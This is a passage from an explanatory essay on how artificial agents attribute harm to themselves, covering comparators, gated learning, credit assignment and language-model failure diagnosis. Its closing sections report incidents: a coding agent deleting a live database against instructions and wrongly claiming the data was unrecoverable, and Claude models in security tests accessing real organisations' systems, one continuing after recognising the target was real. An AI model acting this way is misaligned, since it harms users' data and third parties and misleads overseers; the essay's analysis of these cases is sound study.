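The signal is 1 when the prediction is perfect and falls towards zero as the mismatch grows; λ sets how fast it falls. When the signal drops below a threshold, the program treats the change as possible residue.

With λ = 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the program records nothing when the agent walks across a clean cell and contaminates it. The agent's body moves almost exactly as predicted, with a mismatch of 0.1, so the signal is 0.99. If something then shoves the agent sideways, the mismatch is 2 and the signal falls to 0.02, which makes the shove a candidate for residue even though the agent didn't cause it. REE's *Agency and Responsibility Flow* has the same rule, although it also says that responsibility requires an agent to know that "this change was because of me".

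The comparator covers only the agent's body, whose predictable movements Golden regards as morally neutral. He may have meant it to filter out those movements, leaving a second comparison to find the agent's effects on the world. One part of the page includes such a comparison, between the world after the agent's action and the world after an alternative. But the step-by-step procedure further down only subtracts the world before the step from the world after it, so it would attribute every change in between to the agent. Neither version would help with the contaminated cell, because the filter has already let it through without recording it.

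Golden also describes what happens if the threshold is wrong. If the comparator is too strict, it flags nearly every step, so residue accumulates with every move and the agent ends up in "moral paralysis", treating all its actions as morally significant. If it is too loose, it flags nothing and the agent never accumulates residue. Golden attributes the first failure to a threshold that is too low and the second to one that is too high, but the formula flags signals below the threshold, so these should be swapped. A fixed threshold would also cause trouble when the agent picks up a tool, which changes what its body can do.

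Adjusting the threshold can't fix a comparator that barely distinguishes the two kinds of event. Suppose the agency signal averages 0.8 for the agent's own effects and 0.2 for the world's, and noise moves each reading by up to 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 then separates them perfectly. If the averages are 0.6 and 0.4, the readings overlap between 0.4 and 0.6, and the agent will sometimes mistake the world's effects for its own, or its own for the world's. REE's *Reafference Comparator Family* (2026) notes that these mistakes may look like two separate faults when one poorly calibrated comparator would explain both.

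### The newest results

According to REE's *SD-047* (2026), the comparator failed three of the four parts of a new test in early May 2026, including the basic task of telling changes caused by the agent from changes caused by the environment. Golden concluded that the test world was too simple because it had only one scheduled source of outside hazards, so he added more. He may be right, but he had already attributed earlier failures to use of the wrong module, a mixed representation and unfinished connections. If every failure is blamed on the test setup or implementation, no experiment can count as evidence against the idea itself.

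REE's *SD-031* (2026) describes a comparator for changes in the outside world, which Golden added on 6 June. It also reverses the rule about residue, so that changes the agent caused and predicted count fully, while changes from outside count for less. The new rule fits the project's aim much better, and it stops an agent from avoiding residue by foreseeing the harm it does, as Arkin and Ulam's military robot could. But an agent that pushes a block without foreseeing that it will knock over a vase may still attribute the broken vase to the world.

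In a quick check of the code, the average residual was about 2.0 for changes the agent caused and 22.6 for changes from outside. Golden had not yet scheduled the full experiment, which needs balanced numbers of both kinds of event. On 15 June, the project's dashboard, REE (2026), showed the self-attribution plan as 32 per cent complete, the second lowest of eleven plans, and no later result seems to have appeared.

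In the design for the full experiment, an outside force moves a block that the agent hasn't touched. To pass, the comparator must have an average residual more than 0.1 higher for these events than for the agent's own. The difference in the quick check was about 200 times that threshold, so unless the scale changes, the test looks far too easy. The comparator could also pass by detecting surprise, since the agent can't know when the block will move. A block that moved on a regular schedule would be a harder test.

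## Letting only self-caused events change lasting behaviour

Golden's agent can never erase its moral residue, so it needs a reliable rule for which harms may leave any. Such a rule, or gate, lets an event change what the agent has learned only if the agent's attribution meets a condition. *From Detecting Agency to Doing Work* (Han, 2026) proposes a gate for lasting changes in behaviour and tests it on small simulated agents. Han plans to release the code only when a journal publishes the work, so outsiders can't easily check the results yet.

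### Two predictors, one of which knows the action

To use the gate, an agent has to detect its own influence on what happens. Han takes a measure of this from Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, which trains two predictors on the same stream of observations. One of them receives the agent's action and the other doesn't. The measure is

agency gain = squared error of the predictor without the action − squared error of the predictor with it

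If knowing the action improves the forecast, the action probably affected the outcome. *Agency emerges from asymmetric access to motor information* proposes a nearly identical index.

An agent that relied only on the size of the residual would misjudge both sunrises and unforeseen accidents. With agency gain, it would judge sunrises correctly. The numbers in this table are invented, and every event has an observed size of 10.

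| Event | Prediction with the action | Prediction without it | Agency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shove whose effect the agent foresaw | 10 | 1 | 9² − 0² = 81 |
| A sunrise | 10 | 10 | 0² − 0² = 0 |
| An unexpected gust of wind | 0 | 0 | 10² − 10² = 0 |
| An accident the agent caused but didn't foresee | 0 | 0 | 10² − 10² = 0 |

The measure also detects deliberate harm, which left no residual. It still misses the accident because neither predictor forecast it. The gain will rise once the first predictor has learned from a few such accidents.

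Habitual harm is harder to deal with. If the agent shoves people nearly every time, the predictor that isn't given the action learns to expect about 9.5, and the gain for a shove falls from 81 to 0.25. The same problem arose when Ye trained an agent to maximise agency gain directly. The agent settled on an almost constant action, so knowing the action gave no real advantage in prediction. Another strategy kept an advantage of about 84 per cent by trying out four candidate actions and choosing the one on which the predictors disagreed most.

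Ye also trained a small neural network to represent whether it was currently acting, and tested whether it would keep this record once training no longer required it. In one version, the network's actions affected the signal it had to predict. In the other, noise with matching statistics replaced those actions. Both versions learned to represent whether they were acting, with 95.3 and 91.9 per cent accuracy. Ye then removed the part of the training that required this record and continued for another 5,000 steps. Accuracy held at 94.9 per cent in the first version but fell to 53.9 per cent in the second, close to guessing. Ye concludes that a network keeps such a record only while it helps with prediction, although most of the reported results come from a single run.

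The network was much worse at recording that it had acted a moment ago. Even when it was trained to do this, Ye could recover the fact from its internal state in only 12.3 per cent of the relevant moments. Feeding the network a running trace of its own actions raised the figure to 56.5 per cent. An agent that must link a delayed injury to an earlier action, as Golden's would with a contaminated cell, may therefore need a separate log of its actions.

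### Three conditions for a lasting change

Detecting that one caused something doesn't by itself change what one does next. Han adds the missing step with this rule:

lasting change = learning rate × ownership × agency × salience × direction of the change

Ownership is whether the agent attributes the event to itself. Agency is whether the outcome matches what the agent predicted its action would do, which Han treats as roughly equivalent to Ye's measure. Salience is whether the outcome matters to the agent's own condition or future rewards. Each factor runs from 0 to 1 and the three are multiplied, so if any factor is 0, the event causes no lasting change. Smaller reductions compound, so if all three factors are 0.8, the agent makes only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, of the full change.

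Han's agents have two memories, a temporary store of recent events and a set of lasting parameters. They choose between actions, and the most comfortable one later lowers their "integrity", a number that represents their condition. In the main comparison, Han ran 40 agents of each type, then erased the temporary store and tested them again.

| Agent | Agency score (0.5 is chance) | Avoids harm before erasure | Avoids harm after erasure |
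|---|---|---|---|
| Detects agency, makes no lasting changes | 0.825 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Uses the full rule | 0.828 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Doesn't know its own action | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Has its ownership labels shuffled | 0.828 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The first two agents detected their own agency equally well, but only the second kept avoiding the harm. This supports Han's claim that detection and lasting change are separate abilities. But the first agent was almost certain to fail, because Han had switched off its lasting memory and then erased its only other memory. To test whether lasting memory needs a gate, this comparison would also need an agent that stores every event permanently.

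A version built from simulated spiking neurons has a similar gap. The agent using the full rule avoided the harm in 48 of 50 runs with its temporary memory and in 46 without it. When Han removed the agency signal, the agent never avoided the harm. But it had also learned no difference in risk between the actions, which suggests that removing the signal stopped all events from changing lasting behaviour instead of allowing all of them to change it.

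In a harder task, the agent had to recognise six situations from 24 noisy numbers and choose among five actions. Each situation had its own harmful action, which was also the most rewarding at first. After erasure, agents using the full rule chose correctly 74 per cent of the time, while agents that only detected agency never did. The second group did worse than the 20 per cent expected from random choice because the initial reward drew them to the harmful action and they had nothing left to steer them away from it.

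The eight-task test is better evidence for the gate, since some of the competing agents also had lasting memories but let in the wrong events. Each agent learned eight tasks in turn. During each new task, events that the agent hadn't caused suggested wrong answers to all the earlier tasks. After erasure, agents using the full rule still answered 88 per cent of the questions correctly. Their accuracy on each task had fallen by an average of 13 percentage points since they learned it. Agents that averaged the three factors learned every new task but fell to chance on the old ones. Agents with no agency condition and agents whose gate opened at random scored at chance or slightly below. The random gate let through events at a matching rate, so the full rule didn't succeed merely by learning less.

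Han also reports that agents which replayed old examples forgot nearly everything after erasure. This is weak evidence about replay as engineers normally use it, because Han's version kept the examples in the temporary store and didn't use them to train lasting parameters.

### Twelve hundred events

To show why it matters how the factors combine, Han gave agents a stream of 1,200 events. All three factors were high in 300 of them, which favoured the right action. The other 900 favoured a wrong action, and each failed one condition: 300 belonged to somebody else, 300 had an outside cause and 300 didn't matter. The learning rate was 0.02.

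If the factors are exactly 0 or 1, multiplying them gives each of the 900 events a weight of 0, while averaging them gives each a weight of (0 + 1 + 1)/3, or 2/3.

| How the agent combines the factors | Push towards the right action | Push towards the wrong action | Difference × 0.02 | Han's measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies all three | 300 | 0 | +6 | +5.70 |
| Averages all three | 300 | 900 × 2/3 = 600 | −6 | −6.19 |
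| Multiplies only two | 300 | 300 | 0 | −0.06 to −0.29 |

The agent that averages learns twice as much from irrelevant events as from relevant ones and ends up preferring the wrong action. In the last row, leaving out a factor lets the agent learn from the 300 events that fail only that condition, which cancels what it learns from the good ones. The spiking version gave the same pattern, with +2.38 for multiplying and −1.57 for averaging.

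Much of this is true by construction, as Han acknowledges. The final preference is the sum of the weighted events, so the perfect correlation between the two only confirms that the program adds correctly. For the same reason, changing the learning rate can't turn −6 into a positive number. Han did predict beforehand which direction each rule would push the agent, but anybody who knew the stream could have too.

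The stream also favours the gate over averaging. Only a quarter of its events qualify, and averaging gives the right answer once more than about 40 per cent do. A bigger factor is that the 900 irrelevant events all favour the same wrong action. If they had been split evenly between the two actions, they would have added 300 to each side, and averaging would also have reached +6.

Real events also aren't labelled. In this stream, the design specified each event's ownership, agency and salience. Han says that agency was supplied as ground truth in a test of memory capacity, where multiplying let a memory of a given size hold about 1.5 times as many associations as averaging. Han cites other experiments as evidence that agents can detect agency themselves, but the eight-task test isn't among them. So the tests that best support the gate don't show that it would work with an agent's own fallible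 attributions.

In these experiments, only the agent is harmed. Han defines salience by what matters to the agent, so if the agent injured somebody else without being harmed itself, salience would be zero and the gate would block the event. To prevent this, designers would have to include other people's injuries in the definition of salience. The rule also covers the agent's lasting models of its surroundings, so a warehouse robot that followed it strictly would retain nothing about the rusted bolt.

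### Why random harm cancels out

Some learning programs have no gate and still learn correctly from a mixture of harm they caused and harm the world caused. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probability of each action directly. After each attempt, the program multiplies the return, which is the total reward that followed its action, by a score for that action. The score is the direction in which to change the policy to make the action more likely. Making one action more likely makes the others less likely, so the scores average to zero when weighted by the actions' probabilities.

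Suppose a delivery robot is equally likely to take either of two routes. The score is +0.5 for the first route and −0.5 for the second. On the first, the robot damages a flower bed, a loss of 1. On either route, a thief takes a parcel worth 10 with probability 0.1.

| Route | Theft? | Probability | Return | Score × return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | 0.45 | −1 | −0.5 |
| First | Yes | 0.05 | −11 | −5.5 |
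| Second | No | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Yes | 0.05 | −10 | +5 |

The average of the last column is 0.45 × (−0.5) + 0.05 × (−5.5) + 0.05 × 5 = −0.25. Without any thefts, the average would be 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0, which is also −0.25. The robot wrongly attributes every theft to its route, but it does this equally often for both routes, so on average its mistakes cancel. It learns to avoid the flower bed without detecting the thief. If thefts were more common on one route, their effects wouldn't cancel, and they shouldn't, because the choice of route would then affect the loss.

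The thefts do make the robot learn much more slowly. They raise the variance of the individual corrections (their average squared distance from the mean) from 0.0625 to 2.8125, a factor of 45. To estimate the average correction to within a typical error of 0.05, the robot needs 0.0625/0.05², or 25, trips without thefts and 1,125 with them.

### Separating luck from skill

Programmers usually reduce this scatter by subtracting the average return from each return before multiplying by the score. This doesn't change the average correction, since the scores average zero. For the robot, the average return is −1.5, and subtracting it lowers the variance only from 2.8125 to 2.25, because a theft still counts heavily against whichever route the robot took.

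Subtracting separate averages for trips with and without a theft works much better. The average return is −10.5 when there is a theft and −0.5 when there isn't. The robot always does 0.5 worse than the relevant average on the first route and 0.5 better on the second. Multiplying by the scores gives −0.25 on every trip, so the variance is zero and a single trip is enough.

Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for a program to learn only from the effects of its own actions when nobody tells it which events were luck. In their example, Alice plays badly in a football game with strangers, but her team wins because her partner Megan is excellent. Before the game, Alice had no reason to expect better than an even chance of winning. An ordinary policy-gradient learner in her place would repeat all her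 mistakes because a win followed them. If she instead takes Megan's skill into account afterwards, the win is about what she should have expected, and she learns almost nothing from it.

Alice can use this hindsight because her play had no effect on how good Megan was. Mesnard and colleagues prove that subtracting an estimate based on later information from the return leaves the average correction unchanged, provided that information is independent of the action given what the agent knew when it acted. The return also varies no more around this estimate than around an ordinary one. Their program learns a summary of everything that happened that helps predict the return. A second network predicts the agent's action from the summary, and the program adjusts the summary until it no longer helps with that prediction.

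If information about the action leaks into the summary, the method can mistake the agent's own effects for chance. Suppose the delivery robot's estimate also uses the route the robot chose. The estimate then predicts the damaged flower bed as well as the theft, and subtracting it leaves the robot nothing to learn from. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, because the agent treats the outcome as entirely due to chance. In an artificial task with very little random noise, their program did worse than an ordinary learner because some information had leaked and the program attributed its own effects to chance. As the noise increased, the ordinary learner got much worse, while their program hardly changed.

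Another test used a simulated building with three rooms. The agent can pick up a key in the first, collect ten apples in the second and use the key to open a door in the third. Opening the door earns a reward of 1. In the difficult version, each apple is worth either 1 or 10, depending on the episode, so the apples bring in a total of 10 or 100, which makes the effect of the key very hard to detect. An ordinary learner needed around 3 billion steps before it opened the door 80 per cent of the time. The new method learned much faster. When apples were always worth 1, it did as well as the ordinary learner.

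*Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) describes how to remove the part of the reward that a program's actions don't affect. In one example, a program controls when phones switch between frequency bands, and loses reward for every percentage point of users with poor bandwidth. That reward depends heavily on how many people are using their phones. The program first learns from the full reward while it collects data. The paper's algorithms then search the data for features that the program's actions don't affect, estimate how much of the reward comes from them, and train the program on the rest. If the reward is the sum of these two parts, the best policy stays the same, because the program can't influence the removed part.

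The test used a simulated phone network based on five days of data from 105 cells. Programs trained on the remaining reward finished improving after 165 steps. By then, a program trained on the full reward had made 73 per cent of that improvement, and it needed another 90 steps to catch up.

Removing outside rewards doesn't always help. Suppose the agent's own part of the return has a variance of 9 and the outside part has a variance of 4. If the two parts are independent, the total variance is 13, and removing the outside part lowers it to 9. But if they have a covariance of −3, so that one tends to rise when the other falls, the total variance is 9 + 4 − 6 = 7, and removing the outside part raises it to 9. Dietterich and colleagues built a problem of this kind, and a learner that knew the true division into inside and outside parts learned more slowly. An agent can also overlook its own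 slower effects. For example, if bad service drives phone customers away over several months, five days of data will probably make the number of customers look like an outside factor.

*Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) proves that a learner can need much less experience if it uses the fact that some parts of its situation don't depend on its actions. But *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that if the learner can't observe those parts, knowing that they exist doesn't make the hardest problems easier. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) divides the whole return into a part that the agent's actions caused and a part outside its control.

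In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) rerun each episode with some of the actions changed. The rerun reuses the original random events for as long as the agent is in the same situation and acts in the same way, so much of the luck cancels when they compare the two results. They use the Shapley value to divide the difference among the actions. In one of their tests, the first of about a hundred actions leads either to a branch where the last action determines the reward or to one where the reward depends on a coin toss. Several older methods matched or beat theirs with no added noise, but theirs beat all the others when they added noise three times as large as the biggest reward. The tests were small, and the method needs a way to simulate what would have happened. This simulation at least doubles the number of steps in each episode.

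Li and colleagues normally compare an action with what the agent usually does, which seems to excuse habitual harm, as the average-action baseline did. The robot that does 10 points of damage on 95 per cent of its trips would again get a blame of only 0.5 for each of them. But on each of the rare harmless trips, it would get a credit of 9.5. With scores of 0.05 for the damaging route and −0.95 for the harmless one, the average correction is

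0.95 × 0.05 × (−0.5) + 0.05 × (−0.95) × 9.5 ≈ −0.475.

The robot learns to avoid the damage, and 95 per cent of the correction comes from the harmless trips. A comparison with usual behaviour can therefore be good enough for learning from many trips but badly misleading about any one of them. The robot would learn nothing if it never tried the harmless route.

Researchers have started using similar comparisons to train groups of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) credits each model with the difference between the group's result and the result without that model. When one model thinks about a problem and another solves it, the thinker gets no credit if the solver would have succeeded alone. It also gets no blame for bad advice if the solver would have failed anyway, just as the simplest test of causation cleared Herlau's camper.

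### When a gate helps and when it does harm

The robot can do without a gate only if it makes enough trips for its mistakes to cancel out. Over ten trips, with both routes still equally likely, the total correction favours the route through the flower bed about 28 per cent of the time. This happens whenever more thefts occur on the second route than on the first. Over 1,000 trips it almost never happens. A gate that blocked all the thefts would prevent the mistake from the first trip onwards. This is a strong reason to want one for serious accidents, since people would not accept a robotaxi having enough of them for its errors to average out.

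A gate is also valuable when an agent can't revise what it has learned, as with the permanent residue in Golden's design. And irrelevant events won't cancel out if they all bias the agent in the same direction, as they did in Han's stream, where more of them would only have made the agent more confident in the wrong action.

With a faulty gate, though, the agent can learn to do harm. Suppose the robot's gate wrongly blocks the penalty for 30 per cent of the damage to the flower bed because it attributes that damage to the weather. The expected penalty falls from 1 to 0.7, and the average correction shrinks from −0.25 to −0.175. If the first route has no other advantage, the robot will still learn to avoid it, but more slowly. If that route also saves time worth 0.8, however, it will seem better to the robot by 0.1 when it is actually worse by 0.2. The robot will learn to drive through the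 flower bed and will become more likely to do so with more trips.

The opposite fault, false guilt, is less serious for this kind of learner. If the gate wrongly admits 30 per cent of the thefts, and does so equally often on both routes, they add scatter but still cancel on average. So when an agent learns gradually from many events, false guilt mostly slows learning, while a moral blind spot permanently distorts what it learns. False guilt then does little damage, which lowers the threshold *F* / (*F* + *B*), and the agent should accept blame readily. When it learns from one accident and can't revise the lesson, false guilt does more damage, and the threshold should be higher.

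A gate that misses some kinds of harm more often than others can also steer the agent towards them. If one action does 1 point of damage and the gate always detects it, the penalty is 1. If another does 1.2 points and the gate misses 30 per cent of it, the penalty is 0.84, so the agent will prefer the more harmful action. The agent can find these weak points through ordinary learning, without intending to deceive anybody.

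One way to limit the damage from wrong attribution is to let attribution affect only part of the penalty. *TRACER* (2026) does something similar when it trains a language-model agent to decide how much of each software tool's output to keep. When discarding information causes a failure, the method divides a penalty equally among the tools in use. It then adds a separate credit or penalty for each tool, based on a learned estimate of how much its discarded output mattered. A mistake in that estimate can't cancel the shared penalty.

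The delivery robot could similarly apply half of every penalty automatically and let its gate control the other half. The faulty gate would then remove 15 per cent of the penalty for the flower bed instead of 30. The first route would incur a penalty of 0.85 and save 0.8, so the robot would still learn to avoid it. Half of the penalty for each theft would also apply, which would slow the robot's learning without changing what it eventually learned.

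## Language-model agents explaining their own failures

Unlike a delivery robot that damages a flower bed, an agent built on a language model can try to explain why it failed. The agent acts by writing text, including commands that open web pages or run code, and it leaves a log of everything it wrote. After a failure, people can give the log to a language model and ask what went wrong, and the model will nearly always produce a fluent answer. Many agents also store these answers and reread them before their next attempt, so a wrong explanation can change what they do.

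### Finding the step that went wrong

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can find the cause of a failure in a log. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents took turns working on a question. A program assembled the team of agents in 126 of the runs, which have at most ten steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and have up to 130 steps.

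The model has to identify the agent responsible and the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed. Suppose one agent opens last year's price list at step 3, another adds up the prices at step 7, and a third reports the wrong total at step 9. The decisive error is at step 3, although the failure only becomes visible at step 9. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also distinguishes the symptom of a failure from the decisive error.

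Three experts spent about 84 hours in total reading the logs and labelling the decisive errors. Each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels. They discussed the uncertain labels until they agreed, then checked one another's work. They did not rerun the systems, so the labels are informed judgements about what would have happened without those errors.

The definition also works poorly when a run contains two mistakes and either would have ruined it. Correcting only one doesn't rescue the run, so neither is decisive, just as the simplest test cleared both the camper and the arsonist. Zhang and colleagues' formal version also corrects every later step. Read literally, this makes the first mistake in any run decisive, even a harmless one. In practice, the experts looked for the most serious mistake.

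Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of using a model to find the error. In the first, the model reads the whole log and names the agent and step responsible. In the second, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it labels a mistake. In the third, it picks the half of the log that contains the error, then repeats this with that half until one step remains. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, when it wasn't given the correct answer to the agents' question.

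| Percentage correct | Agent, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, short runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 51.1 | 53.4 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| One step at a time | 26.0 | 32.8 | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| Halving the log | 30.1 | 36.2 | 16.6 | 6.9 |

On short runs, all three methods found the right step less often than guessing would. Reading the whole log was the best way to identify the agent, probably because the model could compare what all the agents had done. Zhang and colleagues also tried identifying the agent from the whole log and then checking only that agent's steps. This found the right step in 12.3 per cent of the long runs but used almost nine times as much text as reading the whole log once.

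The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many runs. All three correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause of failure. That result could help a designer decide which agent to improve, but it wouldn't help explain a particular accident.

Newer models do much better. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on the 126 short runs, and GPT-5.5 named the decisive step in 45 per cent of them. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45 and 50 per cent in repeated tests. The researchers cut each step to 1,500 characters, which may have removed some of the evidence.

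Zheng, Wu and colleagues achieved the best results on the long runs in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026).

| Percentage correct | Agent, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, short runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 67.9 | 52.4 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 46.0 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 82.1 | 50.8 | 35.7 |

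These percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8 found the step in only one more long run than Opus 5 did. *StepFinder* (2026), which uses language models only to encode the text of each step, reports beating earlier methods that ask a model for the answer, at a much lower cost.

The best models now find the decisive step in about half of short runs and fewer than two in five long ones. Some of the answers counted as wrong may be correct, because the labels may contain errors. These results come from models diagnosing other systems' failures, and a model explaining its own might do better or worse.

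Zheng and colleagues found that small models seem to have more information about the error than they give in their answers. They trained a probe, a simple formula that reads a model's internal activity, to pick out the decisive step. When asked in the best way tested, Qwen 7B found the step in 14 per cent of short runs, while the probe found it in 48 per cent. Strengthening the connection between the parts of the model that attended to the error and the parts that wrote the answer raised the model's own score to 30 per cent. But the probe, unlike the model, had learned from runs in the same benchmark that experts had labelled, so part of its advantage may come from learning which steps the experts tended to choose.

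### Changing one step and running it again

A claim about what caused a failure is partly a claim about what would have happened otherwise. A log records only what did happen, so a model reading it has to infer the alternative. Researchers can instead change the suspected step, rerun the system from that point and see whether it still fails.

*DoVer* (2025) describes a system that asks a model for a suspected cause of the failure and turns it into a specific edit. The system keeps everything before the suspected step, makes the edit and lets the agents continue. Finding an edit that works isn't enough, though. In the price-list example, correcting the report at step 9 might also produce the right total, and writing the right answer into the last step would fix almost any failed run. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a similar method that looks for the smallest repair that works. It reports fixing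 a substantial fraction of failed runs in mathematics, programming and two kinds of web browsing.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a run may succeed the second time even if the edit made no difference. Suppose the agents succeed in 20 per cent of reruns from step 3 without any edit, and in 70 per cent if step 3 was the cause and the edit corrects it. If we initially give step 3 a 30 per cent chance of being the cause, a single successful rerun raises this to

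(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.21 / 0.35 = 0.6.

This is better evidence than a plausible explanation alone, but it is far from proof. With 20 reruns of each kind, we would expect about 14 successes with the edit and 4 without it, a difference that would rarely occur by chance.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) lets the agent choose a step again, rather than correcting it, and measures how the whole range of outcomes shifts. Restarting from an early step also gives all the later steps another chance to go right, so the method includes a rule for handling this effect.

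Letting the agent choose again can hide the effect of a bad habit, as can comparing an action with the agent's usual behaviour. An agent that nearly always opens the wrong price list will probably open it again, so most reruns will fail and the step will seem to matter little. Giving the agent the right list would show how much the step mattered.

Replay is harder when other people are involved. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a method that changes one of a model's earlier replies in a conversation, then replays the user's later messages unchanged. But the user might have responded differently to the new reply. An agent that has emailed a customer or deleted a file can't repeat the event, so investigators have to simulate it, and the result depends on how accurate their simulation is.

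### A lesson the agent wrote itself

In 2023, Shinn and colleagues introduced Reflexion, a simple way for agents to learn from their own explanations. As *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes it, when the agent fails a task, it writes an account of what went wrong, and the program puts this account at the start of the instructions for the next attempt. The model itself doesn't change, but the added account changes how it behaves.

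This kind of learning has no learning rate to limit the effect of a single wrong attribution. A note such as "the payment service is unreliable" can change the agent's behaviour completely on the next attempt. If the agent then avoids the service, it collects no evidence that the note is wrong, much as the robot that stopped using a safe aisle would never learn that the aisle was safe. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* warns that in an agent that runs for weeks, one incorrect note could influence thousands of decisions.

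*Honest Lying* (2026) examined the reflections that Reflexion-style agents write about their failures. In 16 simulated household environments where the task involved a particular object, none of the agent's 121 reflections mentioned the right object. Suppose an agent has to put a mug in a cupboard and fails because it keeps picking up a glass. If it concludes that it should have searched the drawers first, it will search the drawers next time, pick up the glass again and perhaps decide that it didn't search thoroughly enough. The agents also repeated nearly identical wrong diagnoses on four programming problems.

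The 16 environments were chosen because the agent was stuck in them, so the result doesn't show how often reflections are wrong in general. The agent was also tested with its memory removed, to see whether the reflections did damage. In some environments, it could solve the task without its reflections but not with them. This is stronger evidence of damage than showing that the reflections were false, because a false reflection might have been harmless.

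The record of what happened is a more reliable source of lessons than the agent's own explanation. When a program extracted the signs of failure from the log, instead of leaving the agent to explain the failure freely, the share of notes that mentioned the right object rose from 0 to 86 per cent. Another proposal is to make the agent cite specific events in support of each note. For example, an agent might have to point to three failed payments before calling a payment service unreliable. That would prevent the agent from inventing failures, but it could still blame the service for three payments that failed because the agent sent an expired password.

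Finding the step where things went wrong may not help an agent avoid the same failure later. *BenchTrace* (2026) compared agents' reflections on a failure with whether they avoided it on a later test. Agents avoided it significantly more often when they had recognised the failure, found the right step and diagnosed the problem correctly. Recognising the failure made no difference by itself, since nearly all agents did. Agents that found the right step but misdiagnosed the problem were, if anything, less likely to avoid the failure.

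These are correlations, and the failures that are easiest to diagnose may also be the easiest to avoid. But the finding is plausible, because an agent that knows it went wrong when it opened the price list, but not that the list was out of date, may stop using price lists. Who&When scores only whether a model identifies the agent and step responsible for a failure, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the model could write a useful lesson.

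If an agent's diagnoses of its own failures were no better than today's best results on short runs, about half of its notes would concern the wrong step. This is a good reason to restrict what it stores in memory, for instance by saving a lesson only after a replay supports it. The agent could also record its confidence in each lesson and delete the note if later attempts contradict it.

### Confessions without evidence

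In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database after he had told it to make no changes. When he questioned it, the agent called what it had done a catastrophic failure and wrote that it had panicked. It also told him he couldn't restore the data, but he later did. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was separating test databases from live ones.

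We know the agent deleted the data from the missing data and the record of its commands, not from its confession. Language models learn from human writing, in which people who have done something terrible often apologise and say that they panicked. Suppose a model apologises in 95 per cent of cases where a user rightly blames it and in 90 per cent of cases where a user wrongly blames it. If the chance that the model was at fault was 0.5 before it replied, the apology raises that chance only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 0.51.

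The apology didn't show that the agent had learned anything either. Unless something stores the lesson, an agent can apologise in one conversation and make the same mistake in the next. Separating the databases would protect users even if the agent had learned nothing.

In August 2025, users shared examples of Google's Gemini failing at programming tasks and then repeatedly calling itself a disgrace. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, said that this was a looping bug and that the company was working to fix it. The repetitions added no evidence that Gemini had harmed anybody, and they contained no information about how to solve the programming problem. Arkin and Ulam's guilt value took weapons away from the robot, but Gemini's self-reproach had no such effect. If an agent had stored that self-reproach as a reflection, it would have started its next attempt with a series of insults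 instead of a diagnosis of the failure.

### When the setup and the models were both at fault

An agent's assurance that it is doing no harm can be equally misleading. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were taking security tests that required them to find hidden information on a simulated network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests.

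Anthropic at first described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model. It also found that the models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself that it wasn't. The newest, an internal research model, stopped when it recognised that its target was real, which Anthropic found encouraging.

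A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) placed more of the blame on the models. The table combines its account with the changes described in a later Anthropic assessment.

| | What Anthropic found at fault | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| **The setup** | An open internet connection; instructions that denied it; no limits on where the models could look; in one case, a fictional target with the same name as a real website; too little live monitoring | Paused external security tests of unreleased models; strengthened the isolation of high-risk internal tests; added a monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a human; asked partners to check the isolation, confirm that each task is solvable and state its limits |
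| **The models** | Reading evidence in ways that favoured carrying on; willingness to do harm to finish a task | Paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks and added monitoring to them; began tightening the rules for dismissing warnings about flawed ones; added tests for both behaviours before release; continued to expand training against such behaviour |

One change to the setup is that Anthropic now wants test designers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". When the old sentence was false, a model that believed it had a reason to treat everything it reached as simulated. The new sentence is an instruction, so it still applies if somebody has left a connection open.

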